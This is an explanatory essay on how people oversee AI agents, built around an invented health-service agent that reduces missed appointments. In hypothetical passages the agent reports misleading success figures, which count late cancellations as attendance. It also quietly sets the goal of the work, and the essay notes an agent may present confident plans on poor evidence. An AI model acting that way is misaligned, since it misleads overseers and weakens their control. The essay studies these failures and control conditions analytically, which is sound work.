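# Human Oversight of AI-Assisted Work: Problem Framing, External Evaluation, Meta-Level Control and the Loss of Supervisory Skill

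## The work a person keeps when an AI system does the rest

Human oversight of AI-assisted work is the set of arrangements that let people monitor an AI system and correct, override or stop it. Engineers have studied such arrangements for decades in aircraft, power stations and factories, where a computer runs the process and a person supervises. The same questions now come up in offices, laboratories and software firms because of AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps without instructions for each one. A chatbot typically answers a question and waits for the next, whereas an agent given a goal will open files, run commands, read the output, change its approach and try again, sometimes for hours, before a person looks at the result.

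Once an AI agent takes over the execution of the work (searching, drafting, calculating and coding), the person responsible for the result has a different job. That job is usually described as deciding which problem to solve, judging the result by independent evidence, and deciding when to continue, change course or stop.

### How much people now delegate

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes ordinary use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, based on about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session has about four turns. In each turn, the person writes an instruction, and Claude then takes around ten actions, occasionally more than a hundred, and produces some 2,400 words of output.

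Anthropic also estimated that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20 per cent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). Claude made the rest, so even by these estimates people and Claude shared both kinds of decision. A Claude model read the transcripts and assigned each decision to the person or to Claude, so Anthropic was using its own product to evaluate that product.

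Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported and counts lines of code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company warns that lines measure quantity over quality. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the code, although human review has become a bottleneck. The figure therefore does not show who decided what the code should do.

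Anthropic is not a typical workplace, and the use of agents is less even elsewhere. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI employees and contractors, analysed the use of Codex, the company's agent. Among people with personal accounts who were active on ChatGPT or Codex over a 28-day period, fewer than 1 per cent had used Codex, compared with 17.3 per cent of users with organizational accounts. But those who do use Codex are delegating larger tasks. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours, on the researchers' automated estimate, rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

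### Where the division of labour comes from

The idea that people should keep the goals and the judging while machines do the routine work is much older than AI agents. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), arrived at it partly by trying to record what he did during his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise, but no two defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. He spent several hours making the data comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was also somewhat embarrassed to notice that his choice of what to attempt depended heavily on how much clerical work it would involve.

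Licklider studied only himself and conceded that the sampling was inadequate, but the study led him to propose a division of work. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, define the criteria and evaluate what the computer produced. They would also guide the general line of thought and handle the rare situations for which the computer had no routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, draw graphs and generally do the work between human decisions.

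Licklider gave people these tasks because the machines of his day were bad at them, and he said people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered unique to it, and he guessed that the partnership between people and machines might last 10 years or 500. A division of work based on what machines cannot do has to change as they improve. Anthropic, writing about its own staff, likewise describes the human advantage in research judgment as holding "for now". Someone who thinks people should set the goals permanently needs a different argument, about who has the right to decide and who answers for the consequences.

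Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied what he called supervisory control, in which a person directs a process through a computer that makes the moment-to-moment adjustments. The computer repeatedly reads a sensor, compares the reading with a setting, and acts, without a person intervening. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain the name by analogy with a supervisor of staff, who gives general directions, leaves the staff to turn them into detailed actions, and receives a summary of the results.

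They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five functions. She plans, which includes setting subgoals and deciding what the computer should control and when it should shut down. She then instructs the computer according to the plan. Sheridan later renamed this step teaching, in a version of the list that *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces. She monitors the automatic operation and makes small adjustments. When necessary, she intervenes in the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, or to act by hand in an emergency. Afterwards she learns from the experience so that she can plan better next time. Monitoring and adjusting repeat at very short intervals, an intervention leads back to fresh instructions after a longer delay, and learning feeds into planning over a longer period still.

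Sheridan's framework applies only partly to AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it suited physical systems with a clear ground truth. A separate thermometer can check a boiler's temperature, but no such instrument exists for a market analysis or a literature review. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that Sheridan's machines mostly carried out goals or instructions that people had specified, whereas a coding agent works out its own way of doing the task. Tsamados and colleagues object that the model of a supervisor overseeing a tool fits conversational AI systems badly, because people instruct them continually during the work and not just before it. They prefer to treat control as something that people and machines produce together.

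Sheridan and Hennessy observed that the supervisor always sees and acts through the computer, so she may be unable to tell whether it is responding to feedback from the process or carrying out a command without using that feedback. A manager who learns about an AI agent's work only from the agent's own summary has much the same problem.

### Three functions

Problem framing means deciding what the agent should achieve, what limits it must respect and how success will be judged.

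External evaluation means judging a result by criteria and evidence that did not come from the system that produced it. An agent's statement that its work succeeded is a claim for the person to test, however detailed it is.

Meta-level control means deciding how the work proceeds: whether to continue, change method, commit more resources, give the agent more or less freedom, or stop. Deciding the content of a particular step is part of execution.

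The older lists sort into these three without much forcing, and so do two recent descriptions of the human role.

| Account | Problem framing | External evaluation | Meta-level control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider | Set goals, form hypotheses, define criteria | Judge the machine's contributions | Guide the general line of thought; handle rare situations |
| Sheridan and Hennessy | Plan; the part of instructing that states goals and limits | The part of monitoring that asks whether the work is satisfactory | Adjust during monitoring; intervene |
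| Park and colleagues, summing up recent research | Define goals | Evaluate outcomes | Intervene when necessary |
| Anthropic, on its own researchers | Choose which problems matter | Choose which results to trust | Recognise when an approach is a dead end |

Two of Sheridan's functions, instructing and learning, fit awkwardly. Instructing used to include specifying how the machine should proceed, but the agent now does much of that as part of execution. Learning has no column of its own because it improves the person's performance of all three functions. It is also the most easily neglected when an agent does the work. A supervisor who seldom practises may be least able to step in when needed, which Bainbridge (1983) called one of the ironies of automation. External evaluation requires more than monitoring did, because a person can monitor an agent all day by reading its progress reports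 without checking evidence from any other source.

The three-part division of the human role is common and goes by several names, but it is not an established standard. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, divides the role in almost the same way, into direction-setting, periodic review and evaluation. Other sources divide it differently. Even Sheridan's own count varied, and *Automation*, a short undated statement by Sheridan, lists six functions, with diagnosing problems as a separate one. Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual coding agents, asked them to draw their workflows, and identified seven stages, including waiting, fixing things by hand and updating reusable instructions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), also about developers, sorts oversight mainly by when it happens: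 control before the first instruction, joint planning, real-time monitoring, and review afterwards.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for AI-produced research results, delegates much of the checking that others leave to a person. Software tools check the code and proofs, and an auditor, which may itself be an AI system, examines whether each piece of evidence addresses the claim as stated. The human owns the questions, the claims, the conditions for accepting a result and every decision that changes what the research claims.

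Sorting by kind of decision allows for a person having to reframe the problem halfway through, or evaluate a draft before the agent has finished. But the three headings leave out some of what people do. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports on several hundred tasks that people carried out with AI agents. It appears to be a developer's account of its own system, so its numbers need some caution. For 588 of those tasks, it records how work resumed after the most serious difficulty. In 447 of them a person helped, including by supplying missing context, diagnosing the fault, editing part of the output or taking over the task altogether. Some of this help is framing or meta-level control, but some is plainly execution, which the person had supposedly handed over to the agent.

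### An invented example: missed appointments

This case and its figures are invented. A regional health service books 10,000 outpatient appointments a month, and patients miss about 900 of them. The clinics' manager gives an AI agent access to the booking records and reminder system and asks it to reduce missed appointments. The agent can work out which patients tend to miss appointments, write and send reminders, change when they go out, and alter the booking rules within limits the manager sets.

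She first has to frame the problem, because the request could mean at least two things. If the aim is fewer empty slots, the agent might double-book any slot where the records suggest a patient will miss the appointment. This fills the clinics, but a patient who can't get to the hospital still goes untreated. If the aim is to treat more patients, evening clinics or help with transport may do more good, though they would cost more and might leave some slots empty. The agent can set out both options and estimate their costs, but it can't determine from the booking records which one the health service should want.

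Suppose the manager chooses treating more patients as the goal. The agent sends text messages a week before each appointment, and the number of missed appointments stays at about 900. It rewrites the messages and sends them the day before instead, but the number doesn't change. It then proposes automated telephone calls. Deciding whether to let it continue is meta-level control. A third attempt might work, but it will cost money and irritate some patients, and the failure of two sets of reminders is some evidence that forgetting was never the main reason patients missed appointments. The manager could allow the calls for a month, tell the agent to look into transport, or stop and ask the reception staff what patients say when they ring to apologise.

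The manager allows the calls. A month later the agent reports that missed appointments have fallen from 900 to 600, and she has to judge whether the fall is real. Three hundred more patients may have attended. But the calls also invite people to cancel, and the booking system doesn't count a cancellation an hour beforehand as a miss, even though the slot stays empty. The agent took its figure from the booking system, so she would learn very little by asking it to check the figure against the same records. The clinics keep their own count of patients seen. If that count has not risen, the service has relabelled its empty slots, and she has to ask again why patients do not come.

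## Being in charge in name and in fact

The clinics' manager approved the telephone calls, and if patients complain, the complaints will come to her. She has formal authority, the recognised right to decide. She also has effective authority, meaning actual influence over the outcome, if she weighed the agent's proposal against what she knows about her patients and would have rejected a worse one. If she clicks "approve" on whatever arrives, her authority is only formal, because the agent's plans go ahead just as they would without her.

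Directing authority, the kind that matters most here, is the power to decide what the work is for, what counts as success, and whether the work continues. Like any other authority, it can be held in name only. It is easy to confuse with doing the work, being legally responsible for it, or being able to block it.

### Doing, answering and blocking

Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, distinguishes who carries out each operation from who governs the work. Governing means setting the goals and criteria, choosing the next step, deciding when to stop and making the final judgment. A person can leave all the searching, drafting and calculating to an AI system and still govern the work, or do most of the steps herself but take the problem, the criteria and the direction from the system.

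Ru's article is a theoretical proposal whose predictions still need testing, but the distinction is already useful. The share of the steps that a person performed does not show who directed the work, and even watching her may not show it. If she reads a report written by an AI system and then submits it, an observer may not be able to tell whether she judged it by standards she had already set or by standards she picked up from the report.

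The law can hold someone liable for work she did not control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that some kinds of civil liability require only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A health service might therefore have to compensate a patient for an AI agent's mistake even if nobody there knew about it.

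Employees can be in a similar position without any lawsuit. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors made the final decision and answered for it. The bank staff had to explain loan approvals and refusals that an automated system had issued. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which the worker remains accountable after the authority has moved to the system. They chose the three fields for contrast, so the interviews show that the arrangement exists but not how common it is.

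With only a veto, the manager can refuse the automated calls, but she can't ask for evening clinics instead or change the measure of success from missed appointments to patients treated. She could spend a year accepting and refusing reminder schemes while the agent, by choosing what to propose, had more influence than she did over what the clinics tried.

### Why the better-informed party tends to decide

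Economists noticed the gap between formal and effective authority in ordinary firms long before AI agents existed. Shareholders have formal authority over directors, but top executives may dominate the directors, and those executives often approve their divisions' projects with little scrutiny. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled mathematically how this happens, using the term "real authority" for effective control over decisions.

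In the model, a boss and a subordinate face several possible projects that look identical at first, and for each of them at least one project would turn out very badly. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects would yield. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends the project he likes best. That project is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that measures how well his preferences fit hers. She accepts, because choosing blindly could be much worse. If neither finds out, they do nothing. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

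*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The agent in fact decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although the boss keeps the right to overrule him. In an invented example, the agent always finds out what the options would do, the clinics' manager looks properly into one proposal in ten, and the agent's favourite plans are worth 60 per cent as much to her as her own. The agent then decides nine times out of ten, and the manager gets 64 per cent of the value she would get from her own favourite plans. Looking into half the proposals would raise that to 80 per cent, before allowing for the time she spends on them.

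In this model, a boss who approves without looking is acting sensibly, given how little she knows. Telling her to be more vigilant won't change much unless information becomes easier to get or she has fewer decisions to make. Aghion and Tirole identify overload as one cause of lost control and urgency as another, since a superior in a hurry has little time to investigate. Directors who first look at the annual report when it is presented to them usually have to accept it.

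The boss also benefits from giving up some control. A subordinate who expects her to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so she may get fewer ideas if she investigates everything. It isn't obvious that this applies to an AI agent, which has no career to advance and no reason to resent being overruled.

An AI agent also differs from the subordinate in the model, who admits when he has learned nothing because a bad project would hurt him too. A bad project does not hurt the agent, so it may present a confident plan based on poor evidence. A manager who approves that plan unread lacks the protection that made acceptance sensible in the model.

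### What control requires

In a 1998 book on moral responsibility, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that a person is responsible for an action when she has what they called guidance control over it. The process by which she decides must respond to reasons, so that in a broad enough range of circumstances she would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. The process must also be her own, meaning that she has taken responsibility for it. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street who needs help may recognise the reason to go out but be unable to go. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but by a process that isn't hers. Someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin has made the method her own and can't use the toss as an excuse.

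Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this account from a single mind to people working through machines. They were responding to a debate about autonomous weapons, in which governments and campaigners widely agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" but had no detailed theory of what it meant. A person's presence was not enough, since she might only be pressing a button whenever a light came on. They proposed two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

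Tracking requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on which those reasons bear. One example of a failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It gave the right answers by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The clinics' agent would go wrong in the same way if its lower count of missed appointments came only from late cancellations.

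Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) specify in *Meaningful human control* that this person must have a proper moral and technical understanding of the system. The person may be responsible because of an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off whether the cockpit systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he checks properly but an engineer's mistake prevents him from doing it, the engineer may be responsible.

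Neither condition requires a particular person to be in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to belong to designers, programmers or legislators as well as to the operator. The clinics' agent could therefore satisfy both conditions by faithfully carrying out a national policy on waiting times, even if the manager had no influence. Both writers also accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals.

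Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, assign guidance control to an identifiable person. They describe a lead researcher who sets the problem, constraints and criteria, hands the work to a team, examines the results, and then accepts, corrects, repeats or abandons the work. In their framework, her duties stay the same if language models replace the entire team. However much of the work the models do, she may present a claim as scientifically warranted only if people have completed the necessary checks and at least one identifiable person takes responsibility for it. She needn't be able to reproduce every technical step, but she must understand the essential evidence and reasoning well enough to defend them. Putting her name to a claim without substantive control doesn't count as taking responsibility. Because the framework is ethical, it sets out what researchers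 ought to do and offers no evidence that those who supervise work this way catch the mistakes.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a rule from work by Flemisch and others on human-machine systems. A person's ability to control a system should be at least as great as her authority over it, and her authority at least as great as her responsibility for it. A health service that makes the manager answer for every message but lets her change only the sending times has given her more responsibility than authority. If it lets her override predictions she has no means of assessing, it has given her more authority than ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate this second problem with a hiring manager who has the final say over candidates but merely signs off an AI system's recommendations.

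The most usable list for judging an individual overseer comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, which sets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option", and so is the right to object in an organisation where nobody acts on objections.
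- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would do.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Someone watching a fleet of driverless cars may fail this condition if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly. A rule that she must write a report each time she overrides the system may give her a reason not to.

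Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

The conditions may also affect each other. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that, in an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. The experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show whether they actually knew less. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about the overseer's job, suggests that more satisfying work could encourage fitting intentions, though it can't rule out bad ones.

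Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness by how well oversight reduces risk. A safety officer could therefore meet all four conditions without having a say in what the system is for. She has directing authority only if her causal power and knowledge extend to the aim and the criteria of success.

### Four managers

Imagine that four different people run the clinics.

An approver's control is in doubt if she doesn't read the plans the agent proposes, or has too many to read. Accepting every plan doesn't by itself prove that she lacks control, because a careful manager would do the same if all the plans were good.

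The director writes no messages and analyses no records, but she is the most clearly in charge of the four, as long as the agent doesn't control how she gets her evidence. She looks at the clinics' own count of patients seen, notices that it hasn't risen, and tells the agent to stop working on reminders and find out how many patients lack transport.

The third manager asks the agent how to approach missed appointments, and it describes the task as a problem of forgetfulness. She then drafts the reminders, chooses the times, telephones patients and adds up the results herself. She controls every step but never considers whether patients forget at all. The agent's description is hers if she knew there were others and chose it, much as the coin toss belongs to the person who decides to toss, but if she never noticed that she had a choice, the agent set the aim of her work.

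The last manager has a button that halts all messages within a second, but she sees no attendance figures or complaints. So although she has a lot of causal power, she is as likely to stop a scheme that is helping patients as one that is harming them.

### "She could have said no"

When something goes wrong, an organisation may defend itself by saying that the manager could have said no, and therefore she was in control. For the conclusion to follow, the argument needs several premises that people seldom state:

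1. She had the right to reject the plan.
2. If she had rejected it, it would not have gone ahead.
3. She knew enough to tell whether to reject it.
4. She was able to give it her attention, reach a decision and act on it.
5. Her power to decide extended to what the work was for and what would count as success.
6. Anyone of whom all this is true was in control of the work.

| Manager | Premise that fails | Reason |
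|---|---|---|
| Approver who accepts everything | 3, and 4 if she has more plans than she can read | She can't tell a bad plan from a good one that she hasn't read |
| Director who executes nothing | None, if independent evidence reaches her | She can reject a plan and also change the aim |
| Person working by hand inside the agent's frame | 5, if she never noticed the frame | She could refuse any step, but the aim never came up for decision |
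| Manager with only a stop button | 3 | She has no information on which to base a refusal |

Premise 2 would fail for any of them if the agent had already sent the messages by the time the plan reached her. Fitting intentions are deliberately left off the list, because a manager who knowingly approves a harmful plan to make her figures look good is a bad overseer, but she is in control and deserves the blame.

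A failed premise doesn't always excuse the manager either. If she had time to read the plans she approved and chose not to, her responsibility traces back to that choice, just as a drunk driver's traces back to his decision to drink. If her employer gave her 400 plans a day, more than she could read, the responsibility traces back to the employer.

### Would different reasons have led to a different outcome?

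A quicker test, suggested by the tracking condition, is whether the outcome would have differed if the manager had had different reasons. The manager wants more patients treated, but suppose she had wanted full clinics above all. The approver would still have let the agent's plan go ahead. The director would have given the agent a different aim and received a different plan. The manager working by hand might have worded her messages differently, but she would still have sent reminders.

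The stop button shows why a difference in outcome isn't enough. Its owner might halt the messages after reading an alarming newspaper article, so the outcome depends on her state of mind, but not on how patients are faring, because she has no way of knowing that. The test requires the outcome to change in the direction her reasons favour, and her reasons to change with the facts.

The test can also wrongly count someone as not in charge. Automated calls might be the best plan both for filling clinics and for treating patients, and then swapping one aim for the other would not change the plan. Trying a range of different reasons is safer, though nobody has fixed how wide the range should be. Part of this can be done in practice by giving the agent the same records with a different aim and comparing the plans. This comparison checks whether the agent responds to the aim, but not whether the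 manager would ever have changed it.

A harder case is one in which the health service's board would have ordered the calls if the manager had refused them. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, she may still be responsible for approving them, because they look at the process that actually led to her decision, and that process may have responded to reasons. Yet her refusal would have been a pseudo-option, since the calls would have gone ahead anyway, so she had no effective authority over them. The test measures influence over the outcome, so blame has to be assessed separately.

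### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these conditions into legal duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk. An agent that only sends appointment reminders may well fall outside that class. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, which Sterz and colleagues analysed, the system must enable the overseer to:

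- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and to miss what it fails to flag;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

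Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people the support they need.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

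Much about the duties is still unsettled. The items in Article 14 apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so what they require depends on the case, and the Act doesn't define effective oversight. European standards bodies are to write technical standards, but meeting a standard creates only a presumption of compliance, so courts must still decide in each dispute whether oversight was effective. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that the article mentions automation bias but no other psychological problem, such as exhaustion or lack of motivation.

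They also notice that the list mentions understanding the system's output but not its input. The clinics' manager could read the agent's figures correctly and still not know what the booking system leaves out of them.

Nothing on the list gives the overseer a say in what the system is for. An organisation could satisfy every item and still leave her with only a well-informed veto, which is worth having but does not give her the authority to direct the system.

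### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can do harm by making bad systems look safe. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on government use of algorithms, such as tools that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine. Others require that a person keep discretion over the final decision, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human oversight.

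Most of the research he reviews suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies require of them. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode their risk-assessment tools, but typically for the worse, by detaining people the tools recommended for release. Explanations of how a system reached its result, a popular remedy, sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more.

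Green argues that if overseers can't correct a system's errors, requiring human oversight gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies adopt tools they should have repaired or rejected. The requirement also shifts blame from the officials who chose the tool to the relatively powerless employee who operates it.

He applies the counterfactual test to the tool itself in discussing *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may only support sentences judges would have passed anyway. To improve sentencing, the score has to change some sentences, and then the court can't offer the judge's independence as reassurance.

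The best reply is that Green's evidence mostly concerns people who lacked one or more of the conditions for effective oversight. The London officers could disregard a match but were poor at judging when they should. Failure isn't inevitable, since Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of a child-welfare screening tool's errors. Sterz and colleagues, who call the evidence mixed, warn against dismissing oversight before it is clear what effective oversight is. An investigator can at least use their conditions to look for reasons why one group of overseers succeeded and another failed.

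This answers the claim that oversight can't work, but most of the objection remains. A definition of effective oversight doesn't show that overworked officials often achieve it, and an agency can claim to meet the four conditions as easily as it can claim to have a human in the loop. Green would keep oversight but require agencies to justify in writing both the algorithm and the proposed oversight, with evidence that the oversight works, and to get public review and approval before using the system. The conditions in Sterz and colleagues fit well into that procedure because they define what the evidence should cover.

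For the clinics, this would mean that before the health service names the manager as the safeguard, it would have to show that someone with her information and workload catches bad plans. If it couldn't, it would have to change her job or withdraw the agent, no matter how many plans she had signed.

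## Problem framing: deciding what is to be solved

The clinics' manager first uses her directing authority when she decides what problem the agent should work on. Donald Schön, who studied how architects, engineers, psychotherapists and other professionals think, called this problem setting. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), he complained that accounts of professional skill dealt mostly with choosing the best means to an agreed end. Practitioners usually start with a troubling situation and have to construct a problem from it by choosing what to pay attention to and deciding what is wrong.

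Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found AI research, drew a related distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). Someone proving a theorem knows what would count as a proof and which steps the rules allow. An architect starts with no definite test of a good house and no complete list of possible designs, and has to work out both while designing. "Reduce missed appointments" is more like the architect's problem. Simon thought the difference between the two kinds of problem was one of degree, and that people spend much of their effort giving a problem enough structure to solve it.

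### The parts of a frame

A frame is the set of decisions that turns a troubling situation into a problem somebody can work on. For work that an AI agent will carry out, it helps to divide the frame into six parts:

- **Goal:** the state of affairs the work should bring about.
- **Boundary:** whom the work concerns, and what it may examine and change.
- **Constraints:** what the work must not do, even if doing it would serve the goal.
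- **Criteria of success:** the measures, and the levels of them, that would count as reaching the goal.
- **Admissible evidence:** the sources that may show whether the work has met the criteria.
- **Stopping condition:** the point at which the work ends or comes back to the person for a decision.

Changing one part of a problem's framing can change which solutions people think of. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of employees who complain that the lifts in their building are slow. Faster lifts would be unsafe, so the designers can do little if they treat speed as the problem, but they can improve the waiting area if they treat the problem as the frustration of waiting. Reframing works, according to the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson in *Restructuring Revisited* (1984), because people search their memory for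 steps that fit their current mental picture of a problem. They get stuck when that picture brings no useful step to mind, and a different picture brings up different steps.

A new frame isn't necessarily better. A pleasant waiting area doesn't help an employee who is late for a meeting, and the building's owner may prefer that frame because its solution is cheap.

### Prompts, specifications and ideas

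A prompt is the text a person sends to an AI system. It may contain all of a frame or almost none of it, and two very different prompts can express the same frame. Prompts and frames are confused partly because the word "goal" has two meanings. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), a study of how AI systems contribute to the goals of joint work, notes that psychologists usually use the word for a desired end state, while some research on AI systems uses it for the action the user requests. The prompt "Write a reminder message" specifies an action but not the desired end state.

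A specification describes in detail what a product must do, but its writer assumes the problem has already been decided. A complete and precise specification can therefore still describe a product nobody needs.

Generating ideas also usually leaves the frame unchanged, since ten designs for a reminder message are all answers to the same question. Shin and colleagues say that people often think reframing means improving the wording of a problem, when the point is to explore what the problem is about.

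### The right answer to the wrong problem

In statistics, an error of the first kind is finding an effect that isn't there, and an error of the second kind is missing one that is. In a 1957 paper on statistical consulting, A. W. Kimball added an error of the third kind, giving the right answer to the wrong problem. Rechecking the calculation won't reveal this error, because the calculation may be correct.

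*Hybrid Human-AI Socio-Technical Environments in the Digital Age* (Fischer, 2026) illustrates problem framing with the example of cockpit doors. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, airlines had to fit reinforced doors that the crew could lock from inside. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. An inspector comparing the door with its specification would have found no fault. The designers had aimed to keep intruders out, but they should have aimed to keep the aircraft under safe control whoever was in the cockpit.

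Fischer himself asks whether such stories are too easy to construct with hindsight. If the captain could always open the door from outside, a hijacker could force him to open it. A better frame would have made the designers face that trade-off but would not have removed it.

### Rewriting the manager's brief

The clinics' agent could make an error of the third kind in at least two ways. Suppose that in one month it flags 1,000 of the 10,000 patients due an appointment as likely to miss it. Of these, 400 would miss it and 600 would attend. The other 9,000 patients miss 500 appointments between them. The agent could refuse to book the 1,000, or it could overbook by giving each of their slots to a second patient. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that patients from the waiting list always attend and that the clinics can see only one patient per slot.

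| What the agent does | Booked slots in which nobody comes | Patients seen | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 900 | 9,100 | The 900 who miss their appointments |
| Refuses the 1,000, with nobody waiting | 500 | 8,500 | 600 more, who would have attended |
| Refuses the 1,000 and fills their slots from the waiting list | 500 | 9,500 | The same 600 |
| Double-books the slots of the 1,000 from the waiting list | 500 | 9,500 | One patient in each of the 600 slots where two arrive |

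If a missed appointment means a booked slot in which nobody comes, each scheme cuts the number from 900 to 500 and does what the manager asked. Changing the aim to "treat more patients" would not rule out refusing patients or double-booking them, because when there is a waiting list, both raise the number seen by 400. The aim must be to treat more of the 10,000 patients who are due an appointment. Refusing patients then fails, because at most 9,000 of the 10,000 get an appointment and only 8,500 come. Double-booking also fails, because it brings in none of the 900 who stay away and may send home some of those who come.

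This is a choice about whom the clinics should put first. A manager who cared most about the waiting list could reasonably allow some double-booking. The manager in this example decides that patients who find it hard to attend have waited long enough, and rewrites her brief:

| Part | First request | Rewritten brief |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reduce missed appointments | Treat more of the patients who are due an appointment, including those who often miss |
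| Boundary | Whatever the booking and reminder systems can change | Anything that keeps patients from attending, including transport and clinic hours; ask before acting outside the two systems |
| Constraints | The existing limits on booking rules | Also: never refuse, delay or double-book a patient because of a prediction |
| Criteria of success | Unstated, so probably the booking system's count of misses | At least 9,300 of every 10,000 patients due an appointment seen that month, with no fall among those who have missed before |
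| Admissible evidence | Unstated, so probably the booking system again | The clinics' own record of whom they saw; booking data may suggest causes but can't establish success |
| Stopping condition | None | Come back after two schemes that don't raise the number seen, or after three months |

With this brief, the agent would have returned to her after the second set of reminders failed, instead of proposing automated calls.

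### How the frame passes to the agent

An agent can't work without a definition of the problem, so it fills in whatever the manager leaves out. This can happen during a morning of routine work without anyone deciding that it should.

By default, the agent looks for a solution involving reminders, because it has access to the reminder system, and measures success by the number of missed appointments, because the booking system already counts them. The manager's screen doesn't present either of these as a choice.

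The agent may then ask a sensible question, such as whether patients should get their reminders by text or by telephone. Whichever the manager chooses, she accepts the assumption that the problem is forgetfulness. She has taken part in the decision and may feel that she made it, although the agent had already assumed the important part, which was what problem to solve. It would be better to ask whether she wants full clinics or more of her patients treated. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proposes that systems connect a request to the broader objectives it serves, which would make such questions more likely.

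A plan comes next, with numbered steps, dates and a budget. The manager checks the steps and finds that each follows from the one before, so she approves the whole plan, including an aim that appeared only in its opening sentence.

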